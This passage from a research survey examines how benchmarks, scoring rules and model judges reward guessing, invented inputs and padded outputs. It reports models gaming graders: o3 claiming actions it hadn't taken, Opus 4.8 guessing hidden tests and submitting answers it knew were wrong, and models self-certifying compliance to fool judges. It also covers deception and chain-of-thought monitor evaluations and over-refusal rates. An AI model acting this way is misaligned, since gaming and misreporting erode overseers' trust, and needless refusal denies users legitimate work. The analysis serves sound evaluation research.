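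The operator may not realise that the model broke the format to report that something was missing, because models also break formats for other reasons. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields.

On the untranscribed tickets, Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON but used its own fields, which gave a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the required format, but a developer could easily write a program that recognises the status and sends the ticket to a person. Usman recommends that companies train models to refuse this way. Software that enforced the original schema would prevent this by blocking the new fields.

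Many pipelines respond to an invalid reply by sending it back with the error message and asking again. Barali and Paudel tried this on lists that were shorter than the minimum. After one retry, the share of these lists with more items than the document contained rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3. The error message repeats the minimum, which again pushes the model to meet it, so an accurate short list can be padded before anyone sees it.

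## Do scoring rules and benchmarks reward guessing?

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing still scores slightly more on average than "I don't know", which scores zero.

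### Why a guess can't lose points

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. So guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is never the best available reply. If some reply earns the point and the number of plausible replies is finite, at least one of them must have a positive chance of being right, even if the model has no information about which.

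The proof assumes that every abstention scores zero. In Anthropic's missing-context test, however, a model passes by asking for the missing attachment, so it gains nothing by inventing one. The incentive to guess arises when a grader compares the reply with an answer key written for an input the model never received.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. IFEval, one of the nine, fits this description poorly because its programs check only the format, so an admission of ignorance passes if it meets the format constraints, such as avoiding commas. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks, MMLU,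 HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, don't reward abstention either.

This scoring can favor a model that makes more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost all of them and has an error rate of more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead.

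### Charging for wrong answers

If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering becomes p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, a benchmark's designer sets t = L / (1 + L) and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would lower the threshold to two thirds.) The table shows how many points an answer is worth with the 3-point penalty, compared with 0 for abstaining.

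| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 25% (a blind choice among four options) | 0.25 | −2.00 |

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. A designer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and nothing for an error.

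Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, an approach they later call an open rubric. Designers can't agree on how bad an error is in general, because inventing an acronym's expansion usually does little harm, while inventing an elevator's capacity limit could be dangerous. Stating the penalty at least gives every model the same information. They also propose adding penalties to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a programming test, because developers give less attention to specialised hallucination tests.

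For the 2026 paper, researchers tested whether scoring rules discourage a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
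|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by seven points, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When each error carried a one-point penalty, all four models scored higher with the safeguard, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty.

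When the prompt did state the scoring, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the prompt says there is no penalty for errors. But in that condition the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gain came from a different procedure.

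### What the argument leaves unproved about training

The inequality shows which behavior maximizes a model's expected score. It doesn't show that developers train models on such scores, or that a model trained on them learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence development in many ways, including the choice of data and training methods. This is plausible, but their experiment compares scores for finished models. To establish that scoring rules cause guessing, researchers would need to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version guesses.

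There is also evidence that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking with rewards for reporting that an input was missing, and it released GPT-5-mini even though the model often declines to answer, which lowers its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers both to scoring and to pretraining, which involves no questions or points. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used as a classifier, by counting statements with a probability above some threshold as valid. If nothing in the training text distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier will make mistakes, and a model that generates statements with the same probabilities will produce false birthdays. They prove that the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, provided that there are many more possible false statements than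 true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

This result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes examples of people saying "I don't know". But it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

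A model might therefore give a false answer because it doesn't know the true one, because training rewarded it for not abstaining, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. To try to separate them, it compares cases that are obscure but real with cases that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the facts in both, but an honest reply differs between them.

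*The Missing "I Don't Know"* objects that changing how benchmarks score answers directly affects training only when a benchmark is also used as training data. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used in both ways. A model trained on it by reinforcement learning gets a reward only if its reply contains the expected number, and the paper links such training to invented tool use. When developers train on private tasks with private graders, changing a leaderboard's scoring would affect the model only by influencing the developers' decisions.

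Penalties can also cause problems in training. If a model abstains in every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so a method that learns by comparing attempts has no difference in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) raises this kind of collapse as a problem for training that penalises errors.

### Benchmarks that subtract errors

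*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, scores wrong answers lower than abstentions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes a sample prompt telling the model to say so if it doesn't know, because this is better than a wrong answer. The prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't give the number of points lost for an error, so it is only partly an open rubric.

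AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer. This rate can rank models differently from the overall error rate. On SimpleQA without the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, 28% against 44%. But Gemini hardly ever abstained, so its hallucination rate would be over 90%, compared with about 86% for GPT-5. A user who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong needs the overall error rate.

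In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each showed correct knowledge of 38.8% of items. They would get the same accuracy score, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of items, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because it abstained far more often.

A model can also abstain too much. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined to answer about half the questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) scores answering and abstaining separately. It found that Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Error penalties discourage this somewhat, since a model loses expected points when it abstains despite being confident enough to answer. But a single total can't show whether a low score comes from too many errors or too much caution.

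Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model, so tests with an open rubric are less realistic in that respect. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "probably 1987, but check".

### How much of a score survives without the images

A benchmark can also give credit for answers that don't depend on the input at all. Asadi and colleagues measured this with what they call a mirage score:

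mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly with the images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 75%. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of medical images, academic subjects and video. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were generally highest for the medical ones.

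Most prompts told the model to select exactly one answer, and the radiology prompt allowed at most three words, so models had little room to say that the image was missing. A model that did so anyway would have received no credit. The scores therefore measure how well models do when they have to answer.

The mirage score also counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a coin toss would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images, a coin would have a mirage score of 71%. For GPT-5.1, the published accuracies on three other benchmarks make it possible to subtract chance from both halves of the ratio:

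| Benchmark | Answer options | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 5 | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 63% | 45% |

The adjusted figures are still high, but they weaken the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeds the gain from adding them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored about 23 points above chance without images and gained another 28 with them.

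A high mirage score shows that accuracy on the benchmark doesn't distinguish answers based on the image from answers based on the question's wording. A developer who selects models by accuracy may therefore choose one that relies on the wording. The score doesn't show that a model ignores the images it does receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim this. A model may read an X-ray correctly and reach the same answer that the wording already suggested.

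Penalties for wrong answers would help only in some cases. If GPT-5.1 lost 3 points for each wrong answer on MicroVQA without images, its total per hundred questions would fall from 44 to about −125. But a model that could correctly guess more than three quarters of the answers from the text would still score above zero.

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them. The questions came from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on X-rays from four American health systems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, on 100,000 of these questions with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, the model scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations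 that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked, but it had not learned to read X-rays. The benchmark's questions and answer options therefore seem to contain enough clues for a small model to do better than experts without seeing a picture. Keeping the test questions secret didn't prevent this, because they had the same regularities as the public ones.

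### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
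4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied this to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, skipping the optional step. Cleaning left only 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
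|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers made without the images had inflated the original rankings, but the evidence is weak. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout, and only second and third place changed. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428, which could easily be chance.

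Cleaning also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would then discard about half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered from the text alone. With four options, the figure is 58%. The actual removal rates of 74% to 77% are well above this, so many of the questions probably can be answered from the text. But these rates don't mean that three quarters of each benchmark is faulty.

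GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, where chance is 20%, which suggests that the cleaning introduces another distortion. B-Clean removes questions that a model answers correctly without the image. The wording of some questions may draw a model towards the same option with or without the image, and B-Clean removes these questions when that option is right but keeps them when it is wrong. The cleaned benchmark therefore contains a disproportionate number of questions whose wording misleads these models, and its scores can understate how well they read images.

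The result also depends on which models are used. Cleaning MicroVQA with GPT-5.1 alone would leave 586 questions, while cleaning with all three models leaves 240. Each additional model can only remove more questions, even if it guesses at random. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models outside the set. Researchers could reduce the role of luck by running each model several times with the options shuffled and removing only the questions it answers correctly more often than chance.

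### Inference, leaked questions and dataset patterns

A model can get a question right without the image for reasons that have quite different implications:

- **Legitimate inference.** The text itself makes an answer likely. A question may describe a patient's age, symptoms and history before asking about the scan, and a doctor would use that information too.
- **Leaked test items.** The model saw the question and its answer, or something very similar, in its training text. VQA-RAD, for instance, draws on a free online database of medical images and cases.
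- **Dataset patterns.** The right options share a feature that has nothing to do with the subject, such as being longer or more carefully worded than the others. A model can learn this from the public questions and apply it to secret ones.

Legitimate inference should carry over to real patients. A leaked answer helps only with the leaked question, and a pattern in the wording of the options doesn't help when a doctor asks a question in her own words. B-Clean removes questions answered in any of these three ways, without distinguishing between them. This makes sense for a test of vision alone, but it also discards questions that combine a patient's history with a scan, as doctors do.

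Other tests can better separate leaked questions, patterns and medical knowledge as explanations for a model's score. Newly written, private questions rule out leaks but not patterns. The text-only X-ray model illustrates this limit. Its base version came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its score probably came from patterns or medical knowledge rather than leaked questions. To tell which, researchers could give the questions without the images to doctors who had never seen the benchmark. If the doctors did much worse than the model, the model was probably exploiting patterns. Telling the model to guess is a less reliable check, since GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it answered as if it had the image.

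Filtering a benchmark once is not enough either. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 48% of its questions right without the images.

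## How can an output be graded so that these failures show?

A grader can catch the five invented bullets about the missing report only if the material it receives shows that there was no report and the scoring criteria include whether the reply admits this.

Programs cannot check some requirements, such as a polite tone or a faithful summary. People or models can grade these by answering a yes-or-no question about each constraint, applying a rubric that an expert wrote for that prompt, or giving one overall verdict.

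### Separate questions and overall verdicts

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten hotel reviews, and its questions include whether each review is one sentence long and whether five are positive and five negative. If any review has two sentences, the answer to the question about length is no. A model's score is the share of questions whose answer is yes.

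Three experts graded responses from five models, always giving a response an overall score from 1 to 5 before answering the questions about it. They agreed with each other more on the questions than on the overall scores, especially for the harder instructions. The order may explain some of the extra agreement, because the experts already knew each response when they reached the questions. Qin and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could answer the questions accurately at a much lower cost than experts.

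Grading each constraint with a separate question shows which ones a model broke, but it misses any failure that no question covers. If the only questions are "Is this a summary?" and "Does it have exactly five bullet points?", a summary with invented bullets passes both. Models whose training rewarded only meeting constraints learned to write nearly empty replies, and those would also pass if every question were about constraints.

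An overall verdict could catch those empty replies, because any reader can see that they are useless. But the verdict doesn't show which requirement failed, and good style can influence it. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an answer's style misled model judges even though the answer followed the instructions less well. Confident, professional prose could likewise lead a judge to overrate an invented summary.

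### Rubrics written by experts

An expert who writes criteria for one particular prompt can include requirements that a general checklist would miss. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics, with up to 20 criteria for each prompt. One rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, names two trails from the previous turn that the reply should have replaced. A grader can check for those names without working out what the user meant.

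A model may grade badly even with a good rubric. He et al. compared model judges with human experts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the judge finds). OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515. After training on experts' verdicts, the Llama judge scored 0.728.

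The published AdvancedIF results use o3-mini as the judge. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by about three points, 77.9% to 74.7%, and o3-mini's errors could easily be large enough to change their order.

A judge's errors accumulate over a list of criteria, just as a model's own errors do. If a response must meet all ten of a prompt's criteria to pass, a judge that wrongly rejects 3% of met criteria, independently, would fail about 26% of flawless responses.

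Because experts are expensive, He and colleagues had a model write the rubrics used for training. Its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.790, so it left out some of their criteria, added others, or both.

The researchers also found that a response's claims about itself can mislead a judge. During training, models added statements such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave those responses high scores. The researchers then added a criterion that checks whether the response is free of such self-evaluation. They report that this criterion, together with one for responses that break off mid-sentence, solved the problem in their experiments.

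### Judges that pass unmet constraints

Goldstein and colleagues tested how much a judge's errors depend on the text it is given. They used 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. Human annotators had decided that the response met the constraint in 227 pairs and failed it in 78. Each judge assessed one constraint at a time and received either the user's full request and the whole document, or only the relevant passage with a short description of its section.

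| Judge | Text shown | Unmet constraints passed | Met constraints rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 68 of 78 | 3 of 227 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 45 of 78 | 6 of 227 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 74 of 78 | 22 of 227 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 29 of 78 | 96 of 227 |

When given the whole document, Gemma wrongly passed 87% of the unmet constraints but agreed with the annotators on 77% of all pairs. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 74%. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge detects violations when most constraints are met.

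Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges mostly fail to find the relevant passage in a long document. Showing only the passage helped Gemma. It made Qwen stricter, but Qwen also rejected 42% of the constraints that the response had met. The researchers chose the pairs partly by Qwen's verdicts on the passages, so its figures in the last row are less reliable than Gemma's.

The whole-document results also come closest here to testing overall verdicts by models. A judge that gives one overall verdict has to find the relevant text for every constraint at once, which is probably harder than finding it for one constraint.

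Newer and larger judges are lenient too. Lee and colleagues had people and seven models label 653 constraints as met, partly met or unmet in responses from a small model. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human labels most often, on 85.8% of constraints. But people had labelled 555 of the constraints as met, so labelling every constraint as met would have matched 85.0% of the human labels, a higher rate than eight of the eleven judge set-ups in the study achieved.

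The judges did detect some violations. Macro-F1 measures this better because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving the rare labels as much weight as the common one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637, while a judge that labelled every constraint as met would score about 0.31. The judges had the most trouble with partly met constraints, which most judges labelled as met more often than as partly met. There were only 33 such constraints, so the exact rates are uncertain.

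A judge may also give different verdicts on the same output. When Lee and colleagues repeated the same request five times, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.7% of constraints, and Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did so on 5.2%. Changing only the order or layout of the judging prompt altered about 3% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of these changes corrected an error and others introduced one.

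Other researchers are more optimistic. *SEQUOR* (2026) concludes that models can reliably judge whether a response meets a constraint, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators. In both, the judge considered one constraint at a time. The *SEQUOR* test also included only satisfied and violated constraints, not the partly met ones that Lee and colleagues found hardest. And a single figure such as 0.82 doesn't show how many violations the judge marked as satisfied.

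### The same task with and without its input

Even a perfect judge can produce a misleading ranking if every test prompt is missing an input. Paired testing avoids this by giving the model each task twice, once with the input and once without. The model should answer the first version and report the missing input in the second.

Suppose researchers test two models on 100 such pairs. When the input is missing, model A invents an answer to 20 prompts and reports that the input is missing on the other 80. It answers all 100 complete prompts correctly. Model B never invents anything, but it wrongly reports a missing input on 15 of the complete prompts and answers the other 85 correctly.

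| What the researchers score | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without input | 80% | 100% | B |
| Prompts with input | 100% | 85% | A |
| All 200 prompts | 90% | 92.5% | B |
| Pairs with both versions right | 80% | 85% | B |

Counting pairs is stricter than averaging the two halves. A model that always reported a missing input would score 50% on the 200 prompts but 0% on the pairs.

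The combined scores don't show which model would make fewer errors in ordinary use, because half of the test prompts lack their input and very few real prompts do. If a share m of real prompts lack their input, model A fails on 0.20m of all prompts and model B fails on 0.15(1 − m), so B fails less often only when m is above 43%.

If one prompt in a thousand lacked its input, then out of 10,000 prompts model A would invent two answers and model B would make about 1,500 false reports. An invention may do much more harm than a false report, which the user can usually correct by asking again, but it would have to do about 750 times as much harm for B to be the better choice. As with penalties for wrong answers, the designer has to decide how bad each error is. A benchmark that publishes both error rates lets users decide for themselves.

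#### RefusalBench and AbstentionBench

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) test for both kinds of error in models that answer questions from supplied passages. For the single-passage version, they started with 100 questions that every frontier model in the study could answer. They then had language models alter the questions or passages to introduce ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts and other flaws. A competent model should still be able to answer after a slight alteration, but it should refuse after a larger one, such as removing the name of the chief executive the question asks about.

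GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It is a more extreme version of model B, and a test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked it near the top.

The answerable questions in the pairs have alterations too, and if an alteration did more damage than intended, refusing could be the right response. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample of 180 test cases, so flawed cases are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's refusals.

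The test's main score also depends on whether the model gives the right reason for refusing, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, which it chooses from a set of codes. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% on sets of several documents. Some of those failures will be refusals for the wrong reason, which would still have protected a user from an invented answer.

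AbstentionBench covers twenty datasets, according to Usman. The gpt-5-thinking model abstained on it more often than o3, but the rates OpenAI published include only questions on which the model should abstain. To tell whether gpt-5-thinking was better than o3 at recognising unanswerable questions or just more willing to refuse, we would also need to know how often each model refused questions it could have answered.

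### Agreement beyond chance

When nearly all outputs deserve the same label, two judges will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of outputs on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

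Usman checked the judge that graded prose replies in *PhantomFill* against a second judge from a different model family. The two agreed on 93% of replies, but their kappa was only 0.61.

To see how both figures can be true, imagine two judges who each label 90% of outputs as invented. If they assigned these labels at random, they would both say "invented" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both say "not invented" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore already 82%. Agreement of 93% covers 11 of the remaining 18 points, and 11/18 is 0.61. With 200 outputs, their labels might look like this:

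| | Second judge: invented | Second judge: not invented |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: invented | 173 | 7 |
| First judge: not invented | 7 | 13 |

The judges disagree on only 14 outputs, but of the 20 that the first judge considers honest, the second accepts just 13. They are therefore much less reliable at identifying the rare honest replies than you would expect from their 93% agreement.

A few wrong labels in prose could not account for GPT-5.5's jump to 100% with required fields, so the main result of *PhantomFill* stands. Usman also ran the judge on posts that came with three replies in agreement, where describing a reaction is correct. It flagged no inventions, so it does not flag everything. However, the second judge and the third, which he used as a reference, were also models. Judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and comparing them would not reveal this.

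The best remedy is to check the judge on a more balanced sample. If each judge labelled half of the outputs as invented, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86. On a lopsided sample, kappa can be low even when the judges rarely disagree. Two judges who each label 98% of outputs as invented would agree on 96% by chance, so a handful of disagreements could bring their kappa down to zero.

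Models can disagree widely even when they follow the same written criteria. When Muhamed and colleagues had several models check the test cases for RefusalBench, agreement between some of them was as low as a kappa of 0.061. The models also approved 91.0% of their own test cases on average, compared with 82.1% of those written by other models. The researchers therefore kept a test case only if every model approved it.

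### When the definition changes

A failure rate can change greatly with the definition of failure, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate of deceptive behaviour on a programming test, the Impossible Coding Task, fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition of deception. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adopted that definition after OpenAI published the card.

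When a task is impossible, a broad definition of failure might count any submission that falls short of the specification, while a strict one might count only those where the model hides the shortfall. Both could be useful, but the strict definition would exclude a model that fails openly.

The new definition also lowered Apollo's summary figure, GPT-5's average rate across 24 test environments, which is now 2.46%. If each environment has equal weight, the fall from 57% to 2.1% in one of them lowered the average by about 2.3 points, so the average would have been nearly twice as high under the old definition. The change also weakened a correlation that had seemed to show GPT-5 behaving better when it noticed it was being tested.

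A mismatch between two graders can have a similar effect. For the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI tested whether a monitor, another model that reads the chain of thought, could tell when GPT-5.4 had misbehaved. A separate grader checked the answers to determine whether it had. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two of these evaluations, Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI reviewed the disputed cases by hand.

In Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for anything suspicious, while the answer grader checked for only one kind of misconduct. When the monitor flagged anything else, it counted as a false alarm. In Memory, the model's reasoning often referred to a hint and appeared to use it, which the monitor flagged. These cases also counted as false alarms because the answer grader detected no effect of the hint on the final answer.

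OpenAI decided to drop both evaluations from future cards until it has fixed the grading. This is reasonable if the scores mostly reflect the mismatch, but OpenAI can't fully rule out other causes. Some of the decline may be real, because GPT-5.4's chains of thought on these two evaluations were much shorter than GPT-5's, and OpenAI finds that monitoring generally works better with longer ones. Leaving the evaluations out also keeps readers from tracking a possible problem across models. OpenAI could avoid this by rescoring the old outputs with the corrected graders and publishing both sets of results.

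### A rubric for a missing input

A sound rubric for the request to summarise an attached report in exactly five bullet points would include the same questions for both versions of the prompt, but the correct answers would differ.

| Question | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say that the report is missing? | Yes | No |
| Does it attribute anything to the report that the report doesn't contain? | No | No |
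| Does it give the report's main findings correctly? | Not scored | Yes |
| Does it have exactly five bullet points? | Recorded separately | Yes |

The first two questions need separate verdicts because a reply can state that the report is missing and still contain invented findings. A general hedge such as "I can't be certain" shouldn't count as stating that the report is missing, and an openly labelled guess about what such reports usually contain shouldn't count as an invention. If the bullet count is recorded separately, a reply that truthfully states the problem in a plain sentence doesn't fail for its format, and a developer whose software needs five bullets can still see how often the format broke.

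The grading also has to meet these conditions:

- **Known input.** The grader has a record of exactly what the model received, including any failed upload, and doesn't have to infer it from the reply.
- **One question at a time.** The grader answers each question separately, with the relevant text in front of it, and gives no credit for a reply's claims about its own accuracy or compliance.
- **Both error rates.** The results show how often the model invents an input and how often it wrongly reports one as missing. A pair passes only if the model handles both versions correctly.
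- **Human checks.** People label a sample with roughly equal numbers of honest and invented replies. The researchers publish the judge's errors in each direction along with its kappa.
- **A fixed definition.** The researchers define an invention before they see the results. If they later change the definition, they rescore the earlier outputs and publish the old and new rates together.

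## Are these failures strategic shortcuts?

Most cases where models ignore instructions or invent missing inputs seem to result from habit or oversight. The clearest evidence that models plan to earn credit is about a related failure, misreporting their own work. Nearly all of that evidence comes from programming and other computer tasks with automated graders.

### What would count as strategy

The five invented bullets would be a strategic shortcut if the model wrote them for the credit it expected. To show this, researchers would need evidence of three things: the model detected that the report was missing, it would have invented less if it had expected no credit for inventing, and its reply hid the fact that the report was missing. The same tests apply when a model violates an instruction, with the unmet requirement in place of the missing report.

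Hiding a gap in the input is weak evidence of a strategic shortcut, because any summary of a missing report hides the gap unless it carries a disclaimer. Reasoning that mentions the gap isn't enough evidence either. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in nearly nine out of ten of the lists it padded. But the form required a minimum number of items, which could explain the padding even if the model wasn't trying to earn credit. The most informative test is to vary the expected credit and see whether the behaviour changes, but researchers have rarely run it.

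Other explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Why the model invents the bullets | If inventing earns no credit | If the user asks whether a report is attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | It registers the gap and expects credit for a summary | It invents less | It may still hide the gap if admitting it costs credit |
| Habit | In its training, summaries nearly always followed such requests | Little changes | It usually admits that there is none |
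| Inattention | It never checks for an attachment | Little changes | It checks and admits that there is none |
| Inability | It can't tell that the report is missing | Nothing changes | It still claims to have the report |

Rewards during training can also create a habit that persists when no grader is involved. Such a habit results from the scoring but isn't a strategy.

Telling a model how its answers will be scored also works as an instruction, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the scoring itself. When Kalai and colleagues announced a penalty for wrong answers, the models that abstained more may have done so to avoid the penalty or because the announcement worked as a request to be careful.

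A better experiment would vary what the model is told the grader can see. Researchers could send the request for a summary with no report attached, and tell the model either that the grader sees only its reply or that the grader also sees whether a report was attached. A strategic model should invent a summary more often when told that the grader sees only its reply, while a model acting from habit should invent one about equally often in both cases.

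### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, said it had completed unfinished tasks, or made up prior experiences. OpenAI also thinks that training can reward models for tricking fallible graders. Such rewards would encourage these kinds of output, but the model could learn to produce them out of habit rather than as a strategy.

Transcripts in which a model discusses the grader are more direct evidence. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning they were. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to please a grader other than by doing the task as intended. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other episodes, it worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline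 score and optimised for it, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

Some of this reasoning appeared in tasks that did not mention grading. In one, a user asked for a promotional post with no hashtags in its body. The model's reasoning listed what "the grader" would likely check, including the absence of hashtags. The list largely matched the user's requirements, so reasoning about a grader probably did no harm here.

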